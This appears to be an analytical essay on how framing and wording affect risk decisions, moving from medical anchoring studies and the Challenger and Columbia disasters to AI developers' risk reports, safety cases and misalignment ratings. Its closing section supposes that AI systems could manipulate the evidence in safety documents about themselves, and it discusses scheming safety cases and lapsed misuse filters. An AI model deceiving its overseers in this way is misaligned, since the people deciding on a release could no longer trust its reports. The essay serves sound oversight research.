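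A board that can only approve or refuse has no intermediate option. If it can also ask for more tests or release the model to a few users, a moderate change in its estimate of the risk may not change its decision.

The middle option doesn't fully explain the result, because doctors with higher estimates did tend to treat more aggressively (a correlation of 0.33). The anchor's correlation with the estimates was 0.51. If the part of the estimate that came from the anchor had influenced treatment as much as the rest, the anchor's correlation with treatment should have been about 0.17. It was −0.01, with a margin of error of roughly 0.15 for 174 doctors, so the experiment narrowly rules out an equal influence.

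Brewer and colleagues suggest that thinking about 90% makes differences near the top of the scale seem larger. A doctor then gives a higher estimate, but 53% seems further from 90%, and so less alarming, than it otherwise would. Some doctors may also simply worry more, and so both give high estimates and treat aggressively. In that case, the estimates may never have affected the treatment.

A similar experiment with 81 HIV-positive patients gave the same pattern. They imagined that a condom had broken during sex and estimated the chance that their partner would catch the virus. Their average estimate was 43% after the low anchor and 64% after the high one, but the anchor had no clear effect on what they would advise their partner to do.

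Accountability did not protect the doctors' estimates. The researchers told some of them that a patient advocacy group would review their answers, and asked them to justify those answers in writing. The gap between the low and high anchors was as large as before. (Only about half as many doctors returned this version of the survey.)

A strict numerical rule could make a board more vulnerable to anchoring than the doctors were, though nobody appears to have tested this. The doctors could choose treatment by feel, but a board that compares its estimate with a written threshold bases its decision directly on that estimate, including any error in it. A developer could anchor the board's estimate by opening its safety case with "our target was a risk below 1%", even though this is no evidence that it met the target.

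### Doctors' estimates and their actions

Doctors' estimates are often too inconsistent to use with a threshold. For *Probabilistic reasoning and clinical decision-making* (2003), 84 doctors estimated the probability of each possible cause of a patient's chest pain. The doctors' totals ranged from 44% to 290% and averaged 137%, and about two thirds were above 100%.

Suppose a doctor treats any condition she thinks is more than 40% likely, and she gives each of three conditions a 45% chance. She will treat all three. If she scaled her estimates to add up to 100%, each would fall to 33% and she would treat none.

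The doctors also disagreed with each other. Their estimates for each diagnosis had a standard deviation of 16 to 21 points. If the estimates followed a bell curve, two randomly chosen doctors would differ by about 18 to 24 points on average. The researchers questioned whether the threshold approach applies when estimates are this unreliable, and recommended formal training. Disagreement this large would matter more to a release decision than most of the wording effects in laboratory studies.

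Yet doctors can make sensible decisions even when they estimate probabilities poorly. De Alencastro and colleagues gave general practitioners short case descriptions in which the symptoms implied a known range of probabilities. Only 29% of the estimates for appendicitis and 39% of those for sore throats fell in the right range, but the doctors' decisions mostly matched the recommended ones.

For appendicitis, the doctors' decisions fitted the true probabilities better than they fitted the doctors' own estimates. Agreement was 0.74 with the true probabilities and 0.61 with the estimates, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In 318 answers, the doctor put the chance of appendicitis below 50%, which should have meant treating only the symptoms, but in 124 of those the doctor ordered tests or started treatment anyway. For sore throats, the decisions fitted the doctors' own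 estimates slightly better (0.70, against 0.66 for the true probabilities).

Perhaps doctors learn which action to take for which symptoms, and think of a probability only when a researcher asks for one. AI boards have much less opportunity to learn this way, because they make few release decisions and may not find out which were mistakes.

Other research suggests that doctors do act on their estimates. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use* (Brehaut, Poses and colleagues, 2007) describes a pilot study in which doctors used their estimates of benefit and harm to choose treatment for heart failure. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, 78.2% of practitioners said they would treat a patient for poor blood flow to the heart after a positive test, even though the true chance of disease was at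 most 11%.

That figure may reflect an inflated estimate or a low threshold. Treating at 11% is rational for a doctor who thinks missing the disease is about eight times as bad as treating a healthy patient.

The anchoring result also doesn't refute the experiments in which a description changed choices, such as the one on discharging a psychiatric patient. Picturing violent patients may change how dangerous the choice feels, whereas an irrelevant percentage may change only the number the reader writes down.

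### Managers deciding whether to adopt AI

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, ran the experiments closest to an AI release decision. They recruited about 500 Americans with management experience for each of two studies. Participants imagined they were executives deciding whether to use AI to score job applicants or small-business loan applications. Each case disclosed a disparity. In the hiring case, 71% of the people the software recommended for technical jobs were men.

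Participants rated how strongly they recommended the software, then gave a yes-or-no answer as if they had to decide immediately. In the first study, some had just read a *Fortune* article arguing that AI can't escape society's biases. Others had read a *Harvard Business Review* article arguing that algorithms can be less biased than the people they replace. The rest read neither. The table shows the effect of each article, in standard deviations, compared with reading nothing:

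| Outcome | AI can't escape bias | Algorithms can be less biased |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of recommendation | −0.28 | +0.19 |
| Yes-or-no decision to adopt | −0.08 | +0.14 |
| Expected chance of a lawsuit or bad publicity | +0.19 | −0.12 |

The pessimistic article clearly weakened managers' recommendations, but its effect on their yes-or-no decision was not statistically significant, even though Cowgill and colleagues conclude that it leads managers to abandon AI. If managers were otherwise evenly split, the estimated effect of −0.08 would mean about four more refusals in every 100 decisions. The optimistic article had a significant effect, estimated at +0.14, which would mean about seven more adoptions in every 100.

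The articles made different arguments, so this study doesn't isolate wording. In the second study, which came closer, participants read an expert's report for or against the software, either in ordinary prose or with the same statements repeated in mathematical notation. The mathematical version also had scientific typesetting and came from a physicist instead of a sociologist, so the expert's credentials might account for any difference.

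When the report opposed the software, the mathematical version lowered adoption by 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly 10 percentage points in an evenly split group, but did not clearly change the strength of the recommendation. When the report favoured the software, the mathematical version raised adoption by about 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The paper gives this rise as 0.27, but that figure is the difference between the effects on favourable and critical reports.

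The yes-or-no results also call for caution because an error in processing the answers seems a real possibility. Participants answered each question again after imagining that engineers had spent six months trying to fix the bias. In the published tables, every effect on the yes-or-no decision reverses in this second round but stays almost exactly the same size. For example, the optimistic article's effect changes from +0.14 to −0.14, and the effect of mathematical notation changes from −0.21 to +0.22. It's hard to see why people would behave like this, and the recommendation scale shows no such pattern.

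The experiments therefore provide good evidence that arguments change what managers recommend, but weak evidence about what managers would decide. Some of the change may also have come from a higher perceived risk to the company, because an article that makes lawsuits seem more likely raises the expected cost of adopting the software even if the manager's view of its bias stays the same.

### Challenger and the missing scatterplot

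The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing seven astronauts. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had recommended against launching in the cold.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each of Challenger's boosters. A year earlier, after a launch with the O-rings at about 53°F, the engineers had found black soot, which showed that hot gas had blown past a primary seal and reached the backup. The forecast for the Challenger launch was 26°F to 29°F, and the engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F.

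The engineers who opposed launching Challenger presented 13 charts in a teleconference. Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of information, argues in his book *Visual Explanations* that these charts concealed the danger. They gave the temperature for only two of the earlier launches and left out the flights without damage, which readers need to see a trend. There had also been a leak on one of the two launches, at 75°F, so temperature seemed not to matter. Tufte plotted damage against temperature for every flight on a single chart. Had the engineers done this, he claims, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

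Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) reject this account, though Roger Boisjoly was one of the engineers and so was defending his own conduct. They say the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's chart because they did not have the temperatures. Boisjoly had requested them four months earlier but never received them.

Robison and colleagues also argue that both axes of the chart are wrong. The vertical axis combines several kinds of damage, while the engineers mainly feared gas getting past the seals. The horizontal axis mixes air temperatures with O-ring temperatures. On the 53°F launch, the air was 11 degrees warmer than the O-rings.

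The engineers' evidence was thin and partly contradictory. In a bench test at 50°F, a compressed O-ring took more than ten minutes to spring back into contact with the metal. But in four ground firings of the rocket at 47°F to 50°F, the seals had held. The engineers could make their best argument, that nobody had any experience of launching at 29°F, without a scatterplot.

An earlier warning in plain language had not stopped the flights either. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to a Thiokol vice president that if a leak seen in one joint happened again in a different joint, it could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". That August Thiokol presented the seal problems to NASA, which decided to keep flying while engineers redesigned the joint.

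Tufte is right that the analysis should have included the flights without damage, and Robison and colleagues accept that the engineers' presentation had flaws. But Tufte's claim that a better chart would have stopped the launch is much harder to support. Thiokol's managers at first accepted their engineers' recommendation not to launch, and reversed it only after NASA asked them to reconsider. They had the same charts both times, so bad charts can't explain the reversal, although they may help explain why NASA wasn't convinced.

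### Proving that a launch is unsafe

Robison and colleagues write that the burden of proof seemed to shift during the teleconference, so that the engineers had to prove Challenger was not ready to fly. Participants disagreed about this. Brian Russell of Thiokol recalled that the discussion was much like a normal flight readiness review. George Hardy of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours.

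Reversing the burden of proof changes the decision threshold and can do so without changing the estimated risk. Suppose everyone in the teleconference had put the chance of disaster at 30%. They would have stopped the launch if the rule was to refuse above 10%, but gone ahead if the rule was to refuse only at 90% or more. Under the second rule, they would still have launched even if a better chart had doubled their estimate to 60%.

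By the threshold formula, a limit of 90% means that a needless delay is nine times as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew. Few people would openly defend that view, but a reviewer can adopt it without noticing by asking "can you prove it will fail?" In a safety case, the burden of proof is supposed to fall on the developer. A board that asks critics to prove that a model is dangerous has abandoned that principle, however well the safety case is written.

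### Columbia and the briefing slides

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the damage destroyed it on its return to Earth. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers used a computer model to estimate the damage and presented the results on slides.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) includes Tufte's analysis of one slide. Its title described the test data as indicating "conservatism", suggesting that the model's predictions were cautious. Only the bottom of the slide showed that the piece of foam that hit the shuttle was 640 times larger than anything in the tests, at 1,920 cubic inches against 3. (Later analysis reduced the ratio to 400.) The slide also used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with different meanings. The investigators thought a senior manager could easily read it without realising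 that lives were at risk.

The slide was presented after the launch, when managers were deciding whether to investigate the damage further. The problem at the launch decision was that the readiness review for Columbia didn't discuss a foam strike on a booster two missions earlier. The head of the mission management team later called the reasoning for flying after that strike "lousy".

The investigators also found faults in the in-flight decision besides the slides. Managers refused the engineers' request for pictures of the shuttle, and the engineers then had to prove that the damage was dangerous without evidence that might have shown it. "NASA inverted this burden of proof," the investigators wrote. The engineers' 40-minute briefing became a three-minute item at the managers' meeting, whose leader rushed to conclude that there was no danger. Worried emails from engineers never reached the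 management team.

Cutting 40 minutes to three also changes the presentation, probably more seriously than a misleading title does. An AI company's executives may likewise see a one-page summary of a long safety case. Good wording in the full document won't help them if the summary leaves out the main doubt.

### Near misses that look like successes

Foam had struck the shuttle on at least seven earlier launches, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. The strikes seemed less worrying each time the shuttle returned safely.

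Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance played a part in preventing failure. They asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, narrowly escaped failure, or failed. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and rated both significantly higher than the one whose mission failed.

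In further experiments, people who read about near misses were more likely to choose a risky option. In one experiment, the two groups' texts differed by only one paragraph. Those who read about near misses felt safer, but did not necessarily give a lower probability of failure. This is almost the reverse of the anchoring experiment, in which the doctors' estimates changed but their choices did not. A company that checks only whether a document has changed the board's estimate could therefore miss its effect on the decision.

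A safe outcome is some evidence of safety. If each foam strike had a 10% chance of destroying the shuttle, there would still be a 48% chance of seven strikes without disaster. That record is therefore only about twice as likely if foam is harmless as if each strike carries that risk. It should reassure a manager slightly, but not enough to stop looking for the cause.

People can take more risks after good luck, even when that luck doesn't predict what will happen next. In three experiments in *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, people who had guessed more coin tosses correctly made riskier bets on their next guesses. Another experiment, which measured risk-taking as a choice between two options, found no effect. That may be because a small change in willingness to take risks alters few such choices.

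The description of a near miss can affect which lesson people take from it. As near-miss researchers explain on PreventionWeb, people can treat the same near miss as evidence that a threat is serious or that it is irrelevant. For example, a developer writing a safety case could truthfully describe the same incident as "our monitoring stopped an attacker" or as "an attacker got past the model's refusals, and only our last safeguard worked". The first description would probably reassure a board more.

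Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a study of farm safety, cites research in which near misses made farmers more careful and other research in which near misses made them less careful.

### Presentation among the other causes

Several influences acted on the Challenger and Columbia decisions at once, and they worked in different ways:

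| Influence | Challenger | Columbia | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Charts without a clear link between temperature and damage | Main limitation at the bottom of a slide | The estimated risk |
| Missing data | Temperatures that the engineers requested | Pictures of the damage | The estimated risk |
| Burden of proof | Engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe, by some accounts | Engineers had to show that the damage was dangerous | The decision threshold |
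| Schedule | Pressure to launch quickly | Pressure to deliver part of the space station | The cost of refusing |
| Authority | Managers overruled the engineers | Concerns did not reach senior managers | Whose estimate counts |
| Past success | 24 earlier flights | Earlier foam strikes without disaster | How dangerous the choice feels |

Schedule pressure can reverse a decision even if every document stays the same. Suppose a rival's launch date triples the loss from refusing, which raises a board's risk threshold from 10% to 25%. The board would then release a model with an estimated risk of 15%, which it would have refused before. Managers whose bonuses depend on the launch date might raise the threshold in the same way without admitting it.

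These influences also affect each other. Managers in a hurry ask for shorter briefings, and engineers who expect resistance may soften the wording of their slides. A misleading slide may therefore be partly a result of schedule pressure as well as a cause in its own right.

A single accident can prove that something is possible or that a general rule is false. Columbia proves that managers can decide not to investigate after engineers place a vital limitation at the bottom of a slide. Challenger shows that a plain written warning of deaths does not always stop flights.

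An accident can't prove that a better chart would have saved the crew, because nobody can repeat the decision with only the chart changed. Investigators also study the documents that preceded disasters much more closely than those that preceded safe flights. The Columbia investigators kept receiving similar slides from NASA officials in place of technical reports, so poor slides had probably preceded many safe flights too. To find out whether poor slides make bad decisions more likely, researchers would need to compare the presentations behind good and bad decisions.

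An experiment could separate the effect of the chart from the effect of the burden of proof. Researchers could give managers the Challenger evidence under another name, using either the original 13 charts or a corrected version of Tufte's. They could tell half of each group to launch unless someone proves it unsafe, and the other half to launch only if someone proves it safe. The managers would not face a real deadline or a powerful customer, so the results would provide little evidence of how much a better chart would help under either pressure.

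## How AI developers' safety documents frame the release decision

Anthropic publishes two main kinds of safety document about its AI models. A system card accompanies each new model and describes what the model can do and how it behaved in tests. A risk report, published every three to six months, covers all the models in public use and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. It assesses both the models and the company's safeguards.

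### Who reads them and who decides

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company's own experts draft a risk report and colleagues comment on it. Both the report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two judge whether the assessment is good enough and decide what to develop and deploy. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, after deciding.

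The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the decision depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. This argument can change the decision even when the facts are the same. Suppose the chance of a serious incident somewhere in the industry is 10% if a company holds its model back and 12% if the company releases it. A board with a 10% limit would refuse release if it applied the limit to the total risk, but approve it if it applied the limit to the two-point increase.

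The increase in risk is the better measure of a single release's effect. But if six companies each add two percentage points of risk, together they add 12, and each can truthfully call its own share small. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its share of the industry's risk is limited.

Developers often have more options than releasing a model or withholding it. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to selected partners, including Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, in April 2026. The company later released Fable 5 to the public with a safeguard that passes potentially high-risk requests to an older model. It also has an internal model, "Model 2", that it does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release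 stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Because developers have these options, the wording of a safety document might change the conditions of a release more often than it stops one, much as doctors who could order tests mostly ordered them whatever their estimate.

### One word for a risk

Anthropic has published a series of short conclusions about misalignment, the danger that a model will act against its developers' intentions. The series began with a pilot report by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025).

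| Source | Conclusion about the risk |
|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, October 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Anthropic on Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| Axios on the August 2026 risk report | "low", raised from "very low" |
| Anthropic on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 2026 | "low rather than very low" |

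Anthropic's April conclusion reports a higher risk than October's under the same label, so a reader who compared only the labels would see no change. None of these conclusions includes a number, so the reader can't tell how much the risk rose. If "very low" meant anything below 1%, the risk could grow ninetyfold, from 0.01% to 0.9%, without changing the label, while a rise from 0.9% to 1.1% would change it. Anthropic also wrote in April that it would need to work faster on its safeguards to keep risks low, which is a more useful warning than the label.

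The labels also combine how likely the harm seems with how sure the company is. Anthropic attributed a rating of "low rather than very low" to greater uncertainty after recent incidents. But greater uncertainty did not change its rating for automated research, the danger that AI will speed up AI development too much for people to manage. According to rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was noticeably less confident in that "low" rating, partly because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

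This difference may be justified, since moving up from "low" might require much stronger evidence than moving up from "very low". But an executive who sees only the ratings can't tell whether a model became more dangerous or the evidence about it became weaker. The two problems need different responses, because more testing could resolve the uncertainty but would not make a dangerous model safer. Rating risk and confidence separately would show executives which one had changed.

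Outside reviewers can also disagree with the reasoning behind a rating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the part of the February 2026 risk report on automated research, with access to some unpublished material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. A decision-maker who read only the rating would therefore have had too much confidence in it, although METR's conclusion does not show that the risk was high.

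Some conclusions depend on a comparison with an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, states that the company had assessed Fable 5's alignment risk as very low, and that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Three weeks later, the August risk report raised the company's general misalignment rating to "low". That report covered models only up to 15 July, before the release of Opus 5. The comparison may still have been right, but a reader who had only the system card would have compared Opus 5 with an outdated rating.

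### What the ratings leave out

Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to cover at least four dangers: help with making known chemical and biological weapons, help with making new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The guide *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the August report leaves out some risks from AI, such as misleading information and mass job losses. The policy also has no separate category for cyberattacks by users, although Anthropic describes safeguards against them in its system cards.

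Several ratings of "low" don't show that the overall risk is low, because they include no estimate for harms the company did not assess. The fault-tree experiments showed that readers tend to give too little weight to causes missing from a list. A policy on catastrophes can reasonably concentrate on a few of them, and Anthropic deals with other harms elsewhere.

A rating can also hide a specific failure. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in the August report, and rud.is notes that the rating for known chemical and biological weapons quietly worsened as a result.

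The Next Web considered this the most serious matter in the report, but most news coverage led with the change from "very low" to "low" for misalignment. Journalists look for a simple story and don't have to decide on a release, but an executive with little time to read 186 pages may also start with the ratings and never reach the details. The length of the gap doesn't show how dangerous it was, since contractors may be less likely than the public to misuse a model. An executive would need to know who the contractors were and whether any had asked about weapons.

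### Safety case or risk report

A developer could give its executives a safety case instead, and researchers disagree about which document is better. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues for risk reports that gather all the significant evidence about catastrophic risk at a company, including incidents, broken commitments, employee interviews and dangers that nobody has enough evidence to rule out. The reports would not have to state how large the risk is.

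Greenblatt's main concern is that writing a safety case, which has to argue that a model is safe, may make researchers worse at noticing signs that it isn't. He expects this to be a particular problem at AI companies, because they probably wouldn't stop if their researchers failed to produce a good safety case, and would press those researchers to make the company look as good as possible. He admits that a company could also press the writers of a risk report to play down their concerns, but those writers' job would at least be to find the best arguments on both sides.

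Before AI companies began to write safety cases, safety engineers had similar worries about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe are prone to this bias and should try to show that it is unsafe instead.

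The best-known example comes from the Nimrod Review, a British inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, which reported in 2009. It investigated the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave found that people involved in the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because Nimrods had flown successfully for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. He recommended the name "risk case" instead. The accident shows that confirmation bias can persist throughout the preparation of a safety case, but people who assume an aircraft is safe could also write a complacent risk report.

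Greenblatt's claim about writers would be fairly easy to test. Experimenters could give two groups of researchers the same model, with hidden faults, and ask one group for a safety case and the other for a risk report. If he is right, the second group should find more faults.

The main argument for safety cases is that developers should bear the burden of proof. If a company must show that its model is safe and can't, the obvious conclusion is that it should not release the model. If it only has to report evidence of danger, finding little appears to be enough to go ahead, and the company can limit how much it finds by choosing not to look.

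The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is limited. Suppose a board refuses release at a risk of 10% or more, and the tests show only that the risk is between 1% and 30%. The board will refuse release if it asks whether the developer has shown that the risk is below 10%, but approve it if it asks whether anyone has shown that the risk is 10% or more, because the answer to both questions is no. If further tests narrow the range to between 1% and 3%, the board will approve release whichever question it asks.

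Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof. But he expects that requiring safety cases would produce bad ones, and doubts that their poor quality would alarm people into acting. He suggests that developers could include a safety case in the risk report, where others could criticise it, and that they should say when they can no longer argue convincingly that their models are safe.

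This is a sensible compromise, because the burden of proof doesn't have to depend on the type of document. A board can read a risk report and still refuse release unless the evidence convinces it that the risk is below the board's limit. It should adopt that rule before the report arrives, because otherwise it may come to treat a lack of evidence as reassuring.

Anthropic's risk reports combine features of both documents. The company promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, but it also argues for a rating. Its employees write the reports, whereas Greenblatt would ideally give the job to outsiders with no financial interest in the company. The policy requires outside review when a report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at other times.

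The burden of proof at Anthropic has also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. Under the current policy, Anthropic recommends that all leading developers be required to make a "strong argument" that they have contained the main risks. Anthropic itself commits to delaying a highly capable model until it has such an argument only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. In its risk reports, it must explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks.

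Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace of AI development. The argument is serious, but it means the same evidence about the same model could lead to a delay one year and a release the next, depending on how far the company is ahead of its competitors.

It can also be hard to tell whether a document influenced a decision. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming. The reviewers also studied the company's safety framework and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but still could not tell whether the safety case had informed the decision to deploy the model. If it had not, its wording could not have affected that decision. The reviewers recommend that others reviewing a safety case ask for an explicit statement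 of which decisions it is meant to support.

### A summary for executives

Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried to put a number on confidence in a safety case. For executives with little time and limited technical knowledge, they recommend a diagram with a short explanation. It would show at least the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, how much scientists agree, and the numerical confidence in the conclusion. In their example, this confidence is low, which they think would rightly lead an executive to ask questions.

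They also suggest that some readers could have a "safety-case on a page", and that writers should define terms such as "unacceptable risk" with a probability and an amount of harm. Such a definition would have helped the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, who had to decide for themselves what "severe harm" meant.

The diagram would make weak evidence harder to overlook than a single word like "low" does. But the presenter's paradox suggests that readers might average the four ratings, so that a clear argument and wide scientific agreement make up for poor evidence. Nobody has tested whether readers of these diagrams do this.

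A one-page version has a similar weakness, because somebody has to choose what to leave out. Barrett and colleagues say that the summary must remain true to the original argument and emphasise what matters most to its reader. A developer who makes that choice can keep every sentence accurate and still omit the main doubt. An outside reviewer could reduce this risk by choosing the one or two doubts that the summary must include.

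Barrett and colleagues also advise writers to use negative wording, such as "a 10% chance of harm" rather than "a 90% chance of no harm", because positive wording may encourage people to take risks. This replaces one framing effect with another. If negative wording makes every risk seem two percentage points higher, a board with a 10% limit will in practice refuse at 8%. It will then be treating a wrongful release as 11.5 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, instead of nine times. The board may prefer to be that cautious, but it should do so openly by lowering its limit. It would be fairer to give both the chance of harm and the chance of no harm.

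No evidence from release decisions supports any of these proposals. Barrett and colleagues say that formal testing would involve a randomised trial with the intended readers, as well as other feedback, and that the people who designed the visuals should not take part in the feedback rounds. They do not report such a trial. It could serve as the experiment the field lacks, in which separate groups read the same AI safety case in different forms and then decide whether to release the system.

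### Testing what decision-makers understand

A good summary doesn't guarantee that an executive understands the safety case. In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues proposed that decision-makers write a "personal understanding statement" to show that they understand enough to make a particular decision. The statement would cover the argument for safety, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for considering that decision instead of an alternative.

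For each of these, decision-makers would have to show that they can follow the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict how changes would affect it, challenge it and say how it might need revising. For example, a board member might have to predict how the estimated risk would change if the filters against misuse stopped working for a month. Other tests would ask people to defend the safety case without help from AI, or to respond to a plausible-sounding AI-written answer with a logical flaw.

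The statement would also list what the decision-maker does not understand and whether it matters. A chief executive who does not know how a test works may need only its result. If the decision depends on an assumption she does not understand, she must learn more about it, give good reasons for trusting someone who does, or treat the gap as a reason not to decide.

This might make decisions less sensitive to wording, because someone who can restate a risk and predict how it would change is probably relying less on the original phrasing. But irrelevant facts still swayed Tetlock and Boettger's students, and irrelevant numbers still swayed Brewer's doctors, even when they had to justify their answers. The statement requires more than a justification, so it may work better, but no one has tried its tests.

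The team tried out the rest of the method in a 12-week role-play. The chief executive of a fictional company, RobotCorp, wanted to use Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work alongside people. Four team members acted as safety experts and decision-makers. They found serious objections to using the model throughout the company, so they limited the proposal to a coding assistant for the product development team. Later they changed the decision from whether to deploy the assistant to whether to invest in developing better controls and gathering more evidence.

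Preparing the statements also showed the team members gaps in their own understanding, even though they had worked on the safety case. This is encouraging, but the people testing the method had helped to develop it, and they had no comparison group, so an ordinary safety review might have led to the same changes. They also did not establish how far trust can extend through the hierarchy of a large company, where the chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.

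### Language models as writers and readers

AI now drafts some safety documents, so the wording a board reads may come from a language model. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, such as "very unlikely" and "almost certain", and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people.

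The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, but generally gave them higher numbers. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. Most models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher numbers than people did.

A model that uses these words could therefore make a risk sound smaller than its own estimate. Suppose it estimates a 12% chance of an incident and writes "unlikely", and the board takes this to mean 8%. The board will then approve a release that it should have refused under its 10% rule. When a model summarises a document written by people, the error could go the other way, because the model may take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the writers intended.

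Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent. They gave the model a number, asked for a word or phrase that described it, and then separately asked what number that phrase meant. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average error of 4.5 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 6.6. The small model Mistral 7B had an average error of 27 points, which is worse than the error of about 25 it would have had by always answering 50.

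Even an error of 4.5 points could raise a reported risk from 8% to above 10% if one AI system turns the number into a phrase for a summary and another turns the phrase back into a number for a table of risks. But the averages cover the whole scale, so errors for small probabilities may be different. Developers have since replaced GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 with newer models. The experiment also used expressions without context. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier research in which models gave the same expression a higher number when they believed the statement it described, and belief affected models' numbers much more than people's.

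Newer models are good at explicit probability problems. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. One set of problems gave the proportion of cases with some condition and the accuracy of a test for it. For example, if 10% have the condition, and the test detects 90% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest, a positive result means a 50% chance of having it. When Jhang asked for a single answer, the models were nearly exact. Griffin and Tversky's students had largely ignored base rates like the 10% here.

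The models also showed little sign of the conjunction fallacy. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and one setting of Gemini 3.8 Flash rated two events together as less likely than the less likely event alone, as logic requires. But GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the pair about two to three points higher, relative to the single event, when Jhang had them judge each statement in a separate conversation rather than together. This suggests that a company using AI to check a safety case should ask about related claims together.

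Models varied widely in how much irrelevant numbers influenced them. Jhang showed them high and low numbers that supposedly came from a random generator, then asked them for factual estimates. A score of 0 means the numbers had no influence, and 1 means the estimates differed by the same ratio as the numbers. The small model Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95, and the larger gpt-oss-120b scored about 0.04. GPT-6.1 Sol also scored low, but it already knew many of the answers.

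Asking a model for several estimates does not reliably improve its judgement. In a later experiment, Jhang asked for several estimates, with and without a weight for each. Asking for weights raised the average error on one set of probability problems by 2.75 points. The positively worded problems gave the success rates of two groups, and the negatively worded ones gave the matching failure rates, but all of them asked for the overall chance of success. Asking for weights also widened the gap between the answers to the two versions by almost four points.

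That is a reason to be cautious about using language models in place of experts to estimate confidence in a safety case, as Barrett and colleagues tried in 2025, although their Delphi procedure may work better than asking for several estimates in one answer. Jhang's problems also contained all the figures needed to calculate the correct answer, whereas a safety case contains persuasive writing and may leave out important facts. A model that handles explicit problems well may therefore not be good at judging safety cases.

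AI can also affect how much people trust a document. Petridis and colleagues cite research in which people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers, and longer explanations made people more confident in the answers whether or not they were right. A developer that uses AI to lengthen a weak safety case could therefore make it more convincing without adding evidence.

A model may even write or check the safety document about itself. In its policy, Anthropic anticipates that AI systems could do much of the research behind risk assessments while also being highly capable of deception. It recommends that developers then consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence. For a release decision, people therefore need to have access to the original test records and to check both the figures in an AI-written summary and the results it leaves out.
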